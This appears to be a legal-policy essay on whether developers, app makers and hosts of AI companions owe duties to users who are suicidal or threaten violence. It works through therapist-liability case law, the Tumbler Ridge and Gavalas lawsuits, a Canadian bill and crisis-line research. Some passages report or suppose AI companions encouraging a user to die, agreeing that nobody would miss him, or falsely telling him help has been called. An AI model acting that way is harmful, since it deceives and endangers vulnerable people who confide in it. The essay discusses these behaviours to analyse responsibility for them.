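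Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that the duty exists whether or not anyone can identify the victim, though this affects which precaution is reasonable. The county could have told the mother, who might then have watched her son. His argument is more consistent with *Tarasoff* than the majority's, since *Tarasoff* had listed warning as only one of several possible steps. The majority's rule is easier to apply and gives therapists and agencies a clearer idea of when they risk liability.

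A therapist's duty to an identified victim can extend to people near that victim. In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), a patient threatened a woman and later shot her while her small son was beside her. The California Supreme Court allowed the boy's claim to proceed along with his mother's because a therapist could foresee that a young child would be close to her.

Two years later, California's legislature enacted section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which gives psychotherapists immunity for failing to predict or protect against a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The statute largely adopted Mosk's position. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains that a 2013 amendment renamed the obligation a duty to protect, which a therapist satisfies by making reasonable efforts to notify both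 the victim and the police.

The immunity proved narrower than some therapists hoped. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the therapist learned of the threat from the patient's father. The trial judge found the therapist immune because the patient had not communicated the threat himself, but the California Court of Appeal disagreed and let the claim proceed. In *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med Center*, a related case the same parents brought against a hospital, the court explained that a family member's report can count when the relative shares it to help evaluate or treat the patient.

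The Northridge decision also held that the parents did not need an expert to prove their claim. Liability under section 43.92 depends on whether the therapist actually believed that the patient posed a serious risk of grave injury to an identifiable person, and jurors can decide what somebody believed without expert help. In the Golden Gate University Law Review, Smith criticises the expansion in *Ewing* and argues that proper use of California's civil commitment process, which depends on someone being able to examine the patient, would protect both confidentiality and potential victims better than more warnings would.

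Other states have gone in opposite directions. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), a psychiatric outpatient in Washington had killed his former partner and one of her sons, and then himself. Over the years he had described suicidal and homicidal thoughts to his psychiatrist but had not named either victim as a target. The Washington Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist owed a duty of reasonable care to anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger, and left a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. Under *Thompson*, the case would probably have failed because the patient had not threatened them.

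In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court refused to create any duty to warn. A patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather but had decided against it. He shot his stepfather within a month of leaving hospital. The state's confidentiality statute allowed a professional to tell medical or law enforcement personnel about a probable imminent injury, but it had no exception for telling the victim or the family. The court reasoned that a common-law duty to warn them would have required therapists to break the statute.

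Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose without requiring it, and four that recognise no such duty. Ten of the states that recognise the duty base it on court decisions alone. A therapist's obligations can therefore differ between states, so a reference to "the *Tarasoff* duty" in a legal brief is unclear unless the lawyer names the state.

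### When the patient is the one in danger

Courts have treated a patient's risk of suicide separately from a patient's threat to a stranger because warning others affects treatment differently in the two situations. The therapist of a suicidal patient knows exactly who is at risk and already owes that person a professional duty, which can make the case seem easier. But a warning would disclose information about the same person it is meant to protect, and the treatment needs that person's trust.

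The California Court of Appeal's *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) is the usual starting point. Melanie and Robert Bellah sued the psychiatrist who was treating their daughter as an outpatient when she took her own life. They said he knew she was likely to attempt suicide and that *Tarasoff* obliged him to tell them. The court disagreed, reasoning that *Tarasoff* had required disclosure to avert danger to others and that extending it to self-harm could discourage people from seeking psychiatric treatment.

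The court also said that the parents had described an ordinary malpractice claim, because a psychiatrist must treat a suicidal patient with the care that good practice requires. They lost because they had sued too late. The remarks about malpractice are therefore dicta, comments that were unnecessary to the result and do not bind later courts, though judges have followed them.

Careful treatment might require a psychiatrist to assess the risk properly, see the patient more often, change a prescription or arrange a hospital bed. CAMFT, the association of California's marriage and family therapists, advises its members that courts expect "reasonable" or "appropriate" steps to prevent a client's suicide, and that no fixed list fits every client. *Bellah* rejected an automatic obligation to tell a patient's relatives, but telling one may still be one of those steps for a particular patient.

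Hospitals have the clearest duty, since they control the patient's surroundings. In two cases from the 1960s, California's highest court allowed claims over patients who had died by suicide on psychiatric wards where staff knew of the danger. Defendants later argued from these cases that only hospitals owe a duty of care to suicidal patients. A trial judge accepted that argument in a case about William Kockelman, whose psychiatrist was treating him for chronic depression outside hospital, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998). The setting affects what a psychiatrist can reasonably do, but the duty of careful treatment also applies to outpatients.

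### Counsellors who are not therapists

AI companions are less like therapists than like the other people someone in despair might turn to. The most important case about such people concerns Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of Grace Community Church in Los Angeles County. The church had more than 10,000 members and about thirty counsellors, who offered guidance based on the Bible and did not present themselves as clinicians.

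In March 1979 Nally survived a suicide attempt. He told two pastors who visited him in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, assuming the staff knew his state of mind. A psychiatrist recommended that he enter a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his father were reluctant, and his parents later turned down an offer to arrange involuntary commitment. He stayed for a time with the senior pastor, who urged him to keep his psychiatric appointments. Eleven days before his death he asked another pastor whether Christians who die by suicide are saved. The pastor answered that a saved person is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in such terms.

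Nally's parents sued the church. An intermediate court held that all counsellors, religious or secular, must refer a suicidal person to a qualified professional. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The court had previously required a defendant to prevent a suicide only where a special relationship existed, as between a hospital and a patient in its care, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. Knowing that he might kill himself did not create such a relationship. The connection between their silence and his death was also weak, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks.

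The California Supreme Court also worried about how a general duty to refer would affect people outside the case. Such a duty might stop volunteers from counselling at all, and it might deter the people who most needed help, if they thought that confiding in someone could lead to involuntary commitment. The judges noted that California law encourages unpaid helpers by protecting many of them from negligence claims, and that a court would struggle to write a standard of care for pastors of every faith.

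Some of these reasons would also apply to a volunteer who writes a character for free. Others would not help a company that charges a monthly fee, because the opinion discussed voluntary, noncommercial relationships. The case also concerned a failure to refer. The parents alleged that the pastors discouraged Nally from seeking professional help, but the evidence showed that they had arranged or encouraged many of his medical visits. *Nally* is therefore poor authority for a defendant whose product told a user that nobody else would understand him.

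Maryland's highest court took a different view of school counsellors in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Nicole Eisel, who was thirteen, had told friends that she intended to kill herself. The friends told a counsellor, and Nicole's own counsellor also learned of it. Both counsellors questioned her, but she denied it, and neither told her parents. She died soon afterwards, away from school, in a pact with another girl.

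The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they have notice of a pupil's suicidal intent. A school stands partly in the place of parents, Maryland had a statute on youth suicide prevention in schools, and the school's own policy told staff to inform parents. The court weighed the burden of making a telephone call against the death of a child. Nicole's denial did not settle the matter, because an adult who works with adolescents should expect some of them to deny suicidal intent. The ruling covers children and depends heavily on Nicole having parents whom the school could reach, so it is less helpful to the family of a 35-year-old who lives alone.

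### What the successful claims had in common

| Defendant | What the defendant knew | Control over the person | Step the court had in mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists, *Tarasoff* | A threat to an identifiable woman | Limited; he was an outpatient | Warn her or her family | Duty to protect |
| Campus police, *Tarasoff* | The same threat | Brief custody, already over | Warn her | No duty |
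| County, *Thompson* | A threat to some local child | Custody until release | None it thought would work | No duty |
| Psychiatrist, *Bellah* | Likely suicide, according to the parents | Limited; she was an outpatient | Treat her carefully | Duty of treatment, none to tell the parents |
| Pastors, *Nally* | A stated wish to have died | None | Refer him to a professional | No duty |
| School counsellors, *Eisel* | Friends' reports of suicidal intent | During the school day | Call her parents | Duty to try to prevent it |

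Every defendant in the table knew something about the danger, but half of them owed no duty. Knowledge of the danger is close to essential for a duty to exist, but it is clearly not enough to create one.

Professional role helps to explain the remaining differences, though the duty in *Eisel* did not depend on a therapist's licence. The counsellors owed a duty because their school had put them in charge of children's welfare and told them what to do about suicide. A company that advertises its companion as emotional support and writes its own crisis policy is slightly closer to the counsellors' position, whereas Grace Community Church had been careful to promise only spiritual guidance.

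The hospital cases show that custody creates the strongest duties, but neither Moore nor Nicole's counsellors could control where the person went at night. In both cases the court identified a simple, specific step that had a fair chance of working. The *Thompson* majority found no such step and rejected the duty. *Nally* fits this pattern less well, because a referral is also a simple step. However, the doctors in that case already knew about the danger, so another referral might have added little.

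A court that adopts this reading will want the family to name the precaution before it decides whether the defendant had a duty to take it. A general claim that the defendant should have helped the user risks the same answer the Thompsons received. A claim that the program should have shown a crisis line's number when the user wrote that he wanted to die is specific enough for the judge to assess.

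### What disclosure costs

The majority in *Tarasoff* called the harm a warning does to the patient "uncertain and conjectural", while Justice Clark thought it certain. Neither had much evidence, and researchers have since tried to supply some.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms. Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law took effect, using the other states to account for nationwide trends. After states imposed mandatory duties, homicide rates were about 5% higher than the comparison predicted. Edwards proposes, much as Clark did, that patients hide violent thoughts or therapists avoid patients who have them, so some people who might have received treatment go on to kill.

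Edwards made a serious attempt to measure an effect that judges had only guessed at, but the finding is fragile. The data were homicide totals, which don't show whether any killer had been in therapy, or whether a therapist had avoided a patient or given a warning. People in treatment commit a small share of killings, so a 5% rise in the total would require a very large change in that group. States may also have passed these laws because violence was already rising for other reasons. Economists have since shown that comparisons of this type can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect varies. The study justifies some caution about mandatory disclosure, but it does not establish that such laws lead to more deaths. Because it measured only homicide, it also provides no evidence about the effects of a duty to report suicidal patients.

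Research on concealment bears more directly on suicide. In *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent mentioned consequences outside the therapy room, above all involuntary hospitalisation. The study can't show how common concealment is, because it included only clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts, and they may be wrong about their own motives. Still, they described much the same fear that the *Nally* court had predicted.

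Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) reviewed the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving it, and found that 78% had denied suicidal thoughts in their last recorded communication on the subject. Some may have hidden a plan so that they would not be kept in hospital. Others may have meant what they said, since suicidal intent can rise and fall within hours. The records can't be used to tell these patients apart, but in either case a duty that begins only when someone admits to suicidal thoughts will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

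Clients seem to stay silent partly because they are unsure what will happen if they speak. Many of Blanchard and Farber's respondents said they would have been more honest if the therapist had explained what would and would not lead to hospitalisation. Therapists are already ethically required to explain the limits of confidentiality at the outset, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Jaffee*. A companion's designer could likewise tell the user plainly, before the first conversation, whether anything he types can ever reach another person.

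## Deciding whether a duty survives when nobody can see the conversation

Messages to a hosted chatbot can reach another person. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, and staff discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, its threshold for making a report. Fortune (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar evaded the ban with a second account. On 10 February 2026, she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

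In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, uses the case to argue that AI companies should owe a duty to protect or warn, modelled on the one therapists have owed since *Tarasoff*. The duty would apply only when software has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. The company would then have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account, contacting someone the user had named or, in extreme cases, calling the authorities.

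Lior thinks this duty would be easier to justify for a company than for a therapist, who has to break a confidence to give a warning. AI companies legally owe their users much less confidentiality, but the possibility of a warning may still deter users from confiding in a company's chatbot. Therapy clients already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences of disclosure, and chatbot users who learn that staff may call the police can move to a model on their own laptop.

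Lior would also consider extending the duty to suicide, and gives an example much closer to the case of the man and Mara. Jonathan Gavalas, a young man in Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after what his father's lawsuit describes as a romance with Google's chatbot Gemini. The complaint alleges that Gemini encouraged him to die so that they could be together, and that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. Under Lior's trigger, the claim would depend on whether a person at Google had reviewed any of those flags. Because a company may not know whom to tell about a suicidal adult, Lior suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

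### The lawsuits and the Canadian bill

The parents of a girl whom Van Rootselaar critically wounded sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), seven federal suits alleging negligence and a defective product followed in San Francisco in April. By September, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province sued in California on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had already denied that political or public relations considerations influenced such decisions, MobileSyrup reported.

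OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The location could matter a great deal because, as Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee points out, no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes this kind of duty, and a British Columbia statute sharply limits what a family can recover when a child is killed. In November OpenAI also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

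In a separate case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make for Tumbler Ridge, where staff had reviewed the account. The families there may have more trouble showing that Van Rootselaar threatened anyone in particular. Under *Thompson*, a therapist in California has no duty to warn unless the patient threatens an identifiable victim. If the messages named no person or school and the court follows that rule, the families could lose even though OpenAI knew a good deal about her.

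The Canadian government's proposed *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Bill C-34, would require a regulated chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expressed suicidal thoughts and direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available at that moment. For threats to others, a new regulator would publish guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, the RCMP. Companies would also have to disclose their own criteria, "if any", for notifying police. The guidelines concern danger to "another individual", so they would not advise a company to report a suicidal user. The therapist cases make much the same distinction between danger to others and danger to oneself.

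The bill would not apply to the man's companion. It defines a chatbot service as one that "communicates over the Internet", which a fully offline program does not do. Lawyers could argue over whether a local app that goes online only for updates meets that definition, but the bill would still cover the app only if it had a large number of users or the government had specifically designated it. Parliament has not passed the bill. As of 5 December, the committee studying it had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

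### False alarms, scale and the incentive not to look

Even trained clinicians struggle to predict violence, and the people who review flagged chats are usually not clinicians. On a service with 200 million users, software that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would give reviewers 200,000 harmless people to consider. Human review should remove many of these errors, and negligence law excuses reasonable mistakes, but neither helps someone who gets a police visit because a reviewer misread a joke. When the concern is suicide, the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response, and showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm.

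A broad duty could also lead companies to read more private conversations, which governments might then obtain. Lior suggests keeping chats closed to staff unless software flags them. A commentary in the Epoch Times similarly complains that the Canadian bill's unclear obligations and heavy penalties would affect how companies act as intermediaries between users and police.

A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason to know less. Lior acknowledges this incentive but expects courts to reject wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, because chatbots are already involved in serious harm. Courts might well reject it if a company switched off a working detector. They would have more difficulty with a company that never hired reviewers, since Lior's own trigger for the duty requires human review.

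A legislature could solve this problem by requiring detection directly. The Canadian bill goes some way towards this. Under the bill, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, but a service can't interrupt a suicidal conversation unless it can recognise one. The software could recognise such a conversation without any employee reading the chat.

### Knowledge, relationship and ability

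The therapist cases suggest a test for deciding whether someone should have stepped in to help a user:

- **Knowledge.** Did the defendant know, or have information that should have told it, that this particular user was in danger?
- **Relationship.** Did it have a special relationship with him, as a therapist has with a patient?
- **Ability.** Could it have done something at the time that was reasonably likely to help?

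A family would usually need to prove all three. *Tarasoff* covers danger that a therapist should have recognised, but the therapist had heard the patient speak. A developer that receives no part of a conversation has no way to recognise the danger.

The table applies the test to the night when the man, offline, tells Mara he wants to die. The last two rows change the set-up for comparison.

| Party | Knowledge of his danger | Special relationship | Ability to act that night |
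|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None | None | None |
| Fine-tuner | None | None | None |
| Character author | None | None | None |
| Hosting site | None; at most a record of the download | None | None |
| App maker | None, unless he contacted it | Doubtful, even if he paid | Only through features already in the program |
| Parent running a home server | Yes, if the parent reads the logs | Yes, if the user is a minor | Yes |
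| Company running a hosted companion | Possible, through flags or staff review | Unsettled | Yes |

Everyone who supplied the offline companion fails the test on knowledge, and almost all fail it on ability too. Even a court willing to recognise a new special relationship would have to identify something the fine-tuner could have done that night.

The answer can change if the user contacts the app maker. Suppose the man emails support to complain that Mara repeats herself, and an employee reads the attached chat log, in which he says he wants to die. The app maker now knows about the danger and can at least reply with a crisis line's number. This comes close to Lior's trigger, although under *Nally* the company could still argue that knowledge alone does not create a special relationship. Whatever the courts decide, app makers should have a procedure for such emails, because it would cost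 very little.

### What the test leaves open

The test applies only to a failure to rescue. A defendant that carelessly created the danger can be liable without knowing about the particular victim, as a car company can be for defective brakes. If a driver died, the family would have to show that the company could foresee the danger to drivers in general and did not take reasonable care.

A family can make the same argument about a companion. Its suppliers could foresee that some users would be suicidal, and published tests show how badly models can respond. They could have designed and tested the companion with those users in mind and warned people about its known faults before download. Suppliers can give users this warning without seeing any conversations because it concerns the product, unlike a *Tarasoff* warning, which is given to other people about a patient.

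In the Raine case, parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. The newsletter Hyperdimensional asked what would happen if the same facts recurred with a model running on someone's own computer, where the developer could not monitor it. With a fully offline model, a similar family would probably lose a claim that the developer should have called for help, but could still claim that the developer had designed or released the model carelessly. How much care each supplier owes depends on what it contributed.

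### When the program detects a crisis

Suppose the man's app includes an on-device safeguard, which works without sending data out, and it correctly classifies his message as suicidal. His family's lawyer might argue that the app maker therefore knew about the danger. Under the doctrine of imputed knowledge, a company usually counts as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and the software is arguably doing a job that an employee would otherwise do.

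The argument is weak for an offline program. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and the person using this one is the man himself. Courts also attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer partly because employees are supposed to pass on what they learn. A disconnected program can't pass anything on, so its maker doesn't learn what the man told it.

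But if a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, its maker may have to explain why. Likewise, if the man's program recorded a crisis and then displayed nothing, that record would be useful evidence of careless design. App makers might decide it is safer to leave out the detector so that no such record exists. To avoid rewarding that choice, courts should also ask whether a reasonable app maker would have included one.

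A court could more plausibly impute knowledge to the maker of a hosted companion, because the companion's flags reach a server where staff can read them. It could decide that a company with 38 flags on one account should have looked at them. If an offline app uploads its flags when the user reconnects, its maker would be in a similar position once the data arrived, though that might be too late to help. Requiring every app to upload its flags would be a much larger step, because users could no longer rely on their conversations staying on the device.

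### Marketing a companion as a confidant

Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington lab, who asked whether a therapist's duty to warn might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist." The suggestion makes sense from the user's side, but a special relationship also depends on the responsibilities the other party has taken on. The man may feel close to Mara even though the app maker doesn't know he exists.

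An app maker's advertising could help establish a duty of care. Under US law, someone who undertakes to protect another person can owe a duty to do it carefully, particularly if that person relies on the promise. An app maker that advertised a companion able to notice a crisis and bring help would struggle to explain why the feature did not work offline. A slogan about a friend who is always there promises only company, and most judges would probably regard it as sales talk. Many local apps also advertise that nobody else will see the conversation, so a family would find it hard to argue that the user expected someone to be watching.

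Mara, the companion character, could tell the man that she has called someone who is on the way, and he might wait for help instead of ringing a friend. A court would probably not treat her words as a promise by the app maker, since nobody at the company wrote them. But testing could have revealed that the model makes such statements, so they would support a legal claim that the app was carelessly designed.

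Marketing will rarely create a duty to intervene in an offline conversation. More often, it will help a family show that the seller should have prepared for suicidal users because it invited people to confide in its product.

### Releasing weights to avoid knowledge

A lawsuit might uncover an email in which a developer's executive recommends publishing a model's weights because hosting the model would mean dealing with suicidal users. The email would appall a jury, but it would not establish a duty to warn. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. The executive believes that some users will be suicidal but has no reason to believe this about the particular user in crisis, and the developer still has no way to reach that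 user.

The email would be far more damaging in a claim about the release itself, because it shows the developer foresaw the danger while it still had control. The family could argue that publishing the weights without precautions was careless. The email might also support punitive damages, which US juries can award to punish a conscious disregard for safety. Most cases will be less clear, because developers also publish weights to support research, attract customers and let people keep their data private.

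Refusing to test a model offers even less protection. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have found out, so a developer can't avoid liability simply by having no bad results on file.

### Should going offline end responsibility?

If companies that host AI companions owe duties to users in crisis and offline suppliers owe none, some companies may release their products as downloads to avoid those duties, leaving users with less protection. This is a good reason to keep some responsibility on offline suppliers, though the incentive is easy to exaggerate because a companion company that moves entirely offline gives up its users' data and much of its control over subscriptions. The incentive is stronger for a developer that earns its money elsewhere.

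Developers are often compared to toolmakers, who don't supervise their customers. Most people would be horrified if a notebook company tried to read their diaries. The comparison is a convincing argument against a duty to monitor conversations, which would require a way to send information out of every private device, but it is a much less convincing defence of what the companion says. A notebook doesn't answer its owner, whereas a companion might agree with a user that nobody would miss him, and the people who trained and tuned the model had a chance to test for such replies. The comparison also suits the developer of a general-purpose model better than a fine-tuner who built a version for intimate role-play.

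The law can reasonably accept both arguments by requiring care before release without requiring surveillance afterwards. OpenAI's First Amendment argument could upset that arrangement. The argument is weaker against the Tumbler Ridge families' complaint that OpenAI warned nobody, because failing to call the police is hardly speech. But if courts gave a chatbot's replies the same protection as a novel, families would find it much harder to sue over replies that encouraged a suicide. Such a suit may be their best claim when the companion runs offline.

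## Choosing a response: what crisis lines, referrals and emergency dispatch achieve

The suppliers of an offline companion must decide before release how it should respond when a user says he wants to die. Most would start with a crisis referral, which in the US usually means 988, the number for the national suicide and crisis lifeline since July 2022. More than 200 local centres answer the calls, texts and online chats. Contacts rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

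That number can save the man's life only if he uses it, the conversation helps him, and the benefit lasts long enough to keep him alive. Sending police or an ambulance without his agreement doesn't require him to call, but it has its own risks. Researchers have studied the conversation far more than whether people call or how long the benefit lasts.

### What a call changes

Gould, Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007). The callers rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain significantly lower at the end of the call than at the start. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) reports similar relief among 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal.

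Callers may say they feel better out of politeness or to get off the phone, so Mishara and colleagues had observers listen silently to 1,431 calls in 2003 and 2004. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of the whole field, describes the results. Callers improved on average, but many of the individual measures did not change. Counsellors never asked about suicidal thoughts in about half the calls, 15.6% of calls fell below a minimum standard, and in four calls the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. The crisis line network has since tightened its rules. Still, anyone comparing an AI companion with crisis lines should take into account that existing lines sometimes fail too.

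Observers in a later study of 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec rated how close each caller was to acting. The rating fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and stayed the same in 76%. Callers report much more benefit than this when researchers ask them whether the call helped.

The best evidence that the conversation itself matters comes from a randomised trial of counsellor training. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, Gould, Cross and their colleagues analysed 1,507 monitored calls to 17 centres. The centres received the training at different times, so counsellors still waiting for it served as the comparison. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 74% higher with a trained counsellor. Trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about plans or past attempts, but they did more to explore callers'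 reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying.

The trial shows that a better conversation leaves callers in a better state, at least for the moment. Everyone in it spoke to somebody, so it can't show how they would have done without calling. Nearly all crisis-line research has this gap, because it would be unethical to leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered. People also tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

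Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines published between 1990 and May 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and one of these, which involved the families and friends of suicidal men, reported its participant numbers inconsistently. A 2026 review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, covers nine studies of telephone lines in several countries. All nine found that suicidal distress fell after the call, although they measured it in different ways. The evidence that calls bring short-term relief is consistent, but most of it is weak.

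### After the caller hangs up

Gould, Kalafat and colleagues tried to reach their 1,085 suicidal callers again within three weeks and assessed 380 of them (35%). Among those 380, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not, and 43.2% had thought about suicide again.

The missing 65% may well have been doing worse. In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, researchers followed 2,000 young callers to a Chinese hotline for a year and lost touch with only 17.2%. The callers they lost were more likely to have started the original call with high suicidal intent. Of the rest, 16.8% carried out a suicidal act within the year. If the same pattern holds in the US, studies that lose most of their callers will make crisis lines look more effective than they are.

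Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after a call for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. Of these, 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot, and this is the figure that defenders of 988 are most likely to quote. The call had helped 97.7% by their own account, though 40.8% had thought about suicide since.

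The 88.1% probably reflects gratitude as well as prevention. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts when they called. Only 44 said the question of whether the call had stopped them didn't apply, and seven more said it had not stopped them at all. So more than fifty people must have credited the call with preventing something they said they were not at all likely to do. The sample is also favourable, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services.

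The interviews are more useful as a guide to what callers value. Callers who felt that the counsellor listened, worked on the problem with them and took care over their safety reported better results on every measure, including fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. A referral to mental health services made no detectable difference on any of these measures. People who were already feeling better may have remembered their counsellor more kindly, but the training trial's results are consistent with the interviews.

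A referral can help only if the person follows it up and a service is available. Hoffberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which counsellors referred 654 callers to health care and 41.9% followed through. The rate was much higher among the 13,444 veterans whom the Veterans Crisis Line referred to the veterans' health system in 2010. Within a week, 71% of those new to the system and 91% of those who had used it before attended in person. Some of the previous users would have had appointments anyway, but the figure for newcomers suggests that people are more likely to use a referral when a particular service is expecting them.

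Some centres also call people back. In a 2018 study that Gould and colleagues summarise, 80% of callers who received follow-up calls said these had stopped them from killing themselves, but the study had no comparison group. A French trial with a comparison group followed 605 patients after discharge from emergency care, some of whom received telephone calls one and three months later. According to *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, the calls made no significant difference to new attempts or deaths over 13 months. This is disappointing, though a call a month later differs from one the next day. American crisis centres still can't tell from their own records whether follow-up calls work. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) says the centres lack meaningful data on how callers fare afterwards.

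### Has 988 reduced the number of suicides?

The studies so far mostly measure feelings. Evidence on deaths has to come from whole populations, and it conflicts.

Older research was mildly encouraging. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a 1997 analysis that pooled 14 studies of suicide prevention centres and found a significant overall preventive effect. That analysis does not cover 988, which began 25 years later with a shorter number and more than $1.5 billion in extra funding.

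In April 2026 Patel, Liu and Jena published the first widely reported estimate for 988 in JAMA. They used death records from 1999 onwards to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 actual deaths, compared with a forecast of 39,901.

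| Group | Rise in 988 calls answered each month | Suicide deaths compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All aged 15 to 34 | Not given | 11.0% lower |
| Aged 15 to 34, ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Aged 15 to 34, ten states with the smallest rise | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |
| Aged 65 and over, who use 988 less | Not given | 4.5% lower |

The researchers take the difference between the two groups of states as a sign that 988 is working. The third row weakens that case, because where calls rose by less than a quarter, deaths were still 10.6% below the forecast, almost the same as for the country as a whole. Most of the national shortfall therefore probably has some other cause, or the forecast was too high. There was no similar fall in England, which is evidence against a trend common to many countries but not against an American one.

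The remaining gap of 7.6 percentage points between the groups of states may also have another explanation. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that states where people use 988 more may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*).

In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) tried to get round that problem by comparing states. Before 988, centres in some states left a much larger share of calls unanswered than centres in others, so the new funding could improve service more in those states. Service there did improve, and those states answered more calls themselves. But their suicide deaths did not fall detectably compared with other states, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run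 reduction.

This is the better-designed study, because it compares states by a weakness that existed before 988 began. One limit is that a national back-up centre could answer calls that a state's centres missed, so part of the improvement was a change in which centre answered. The study also can't show that calling is useless for the person who calls. If most people who die by suicide never contact a line, a service could help many of its callers without much effect on the national suicide total. In that case, the greatest room for improvement is in getting people to call.

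### Do people who see a number use it?

Online services have displayed hotline numbers for years without knowing much about what happens next. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically.

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national helpline's website. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, even though they are already on a suicide prevention site.

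Two randomised trials have tested whether a better message would help. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran one on Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and support one another. Software identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the doubtful cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked half of them how likely they were to use the services, and anyone who didn't answer "very likely" could choose a reason and read two or three sentences addressing it.

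Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reasons against using them were that people "just want to chat" and that their thoughts were too intense. In the app's follow-up, typically about 11 hours later, people who had been offered the extra step were 23% more likely, in relative terms, to say they had tried one of the services.

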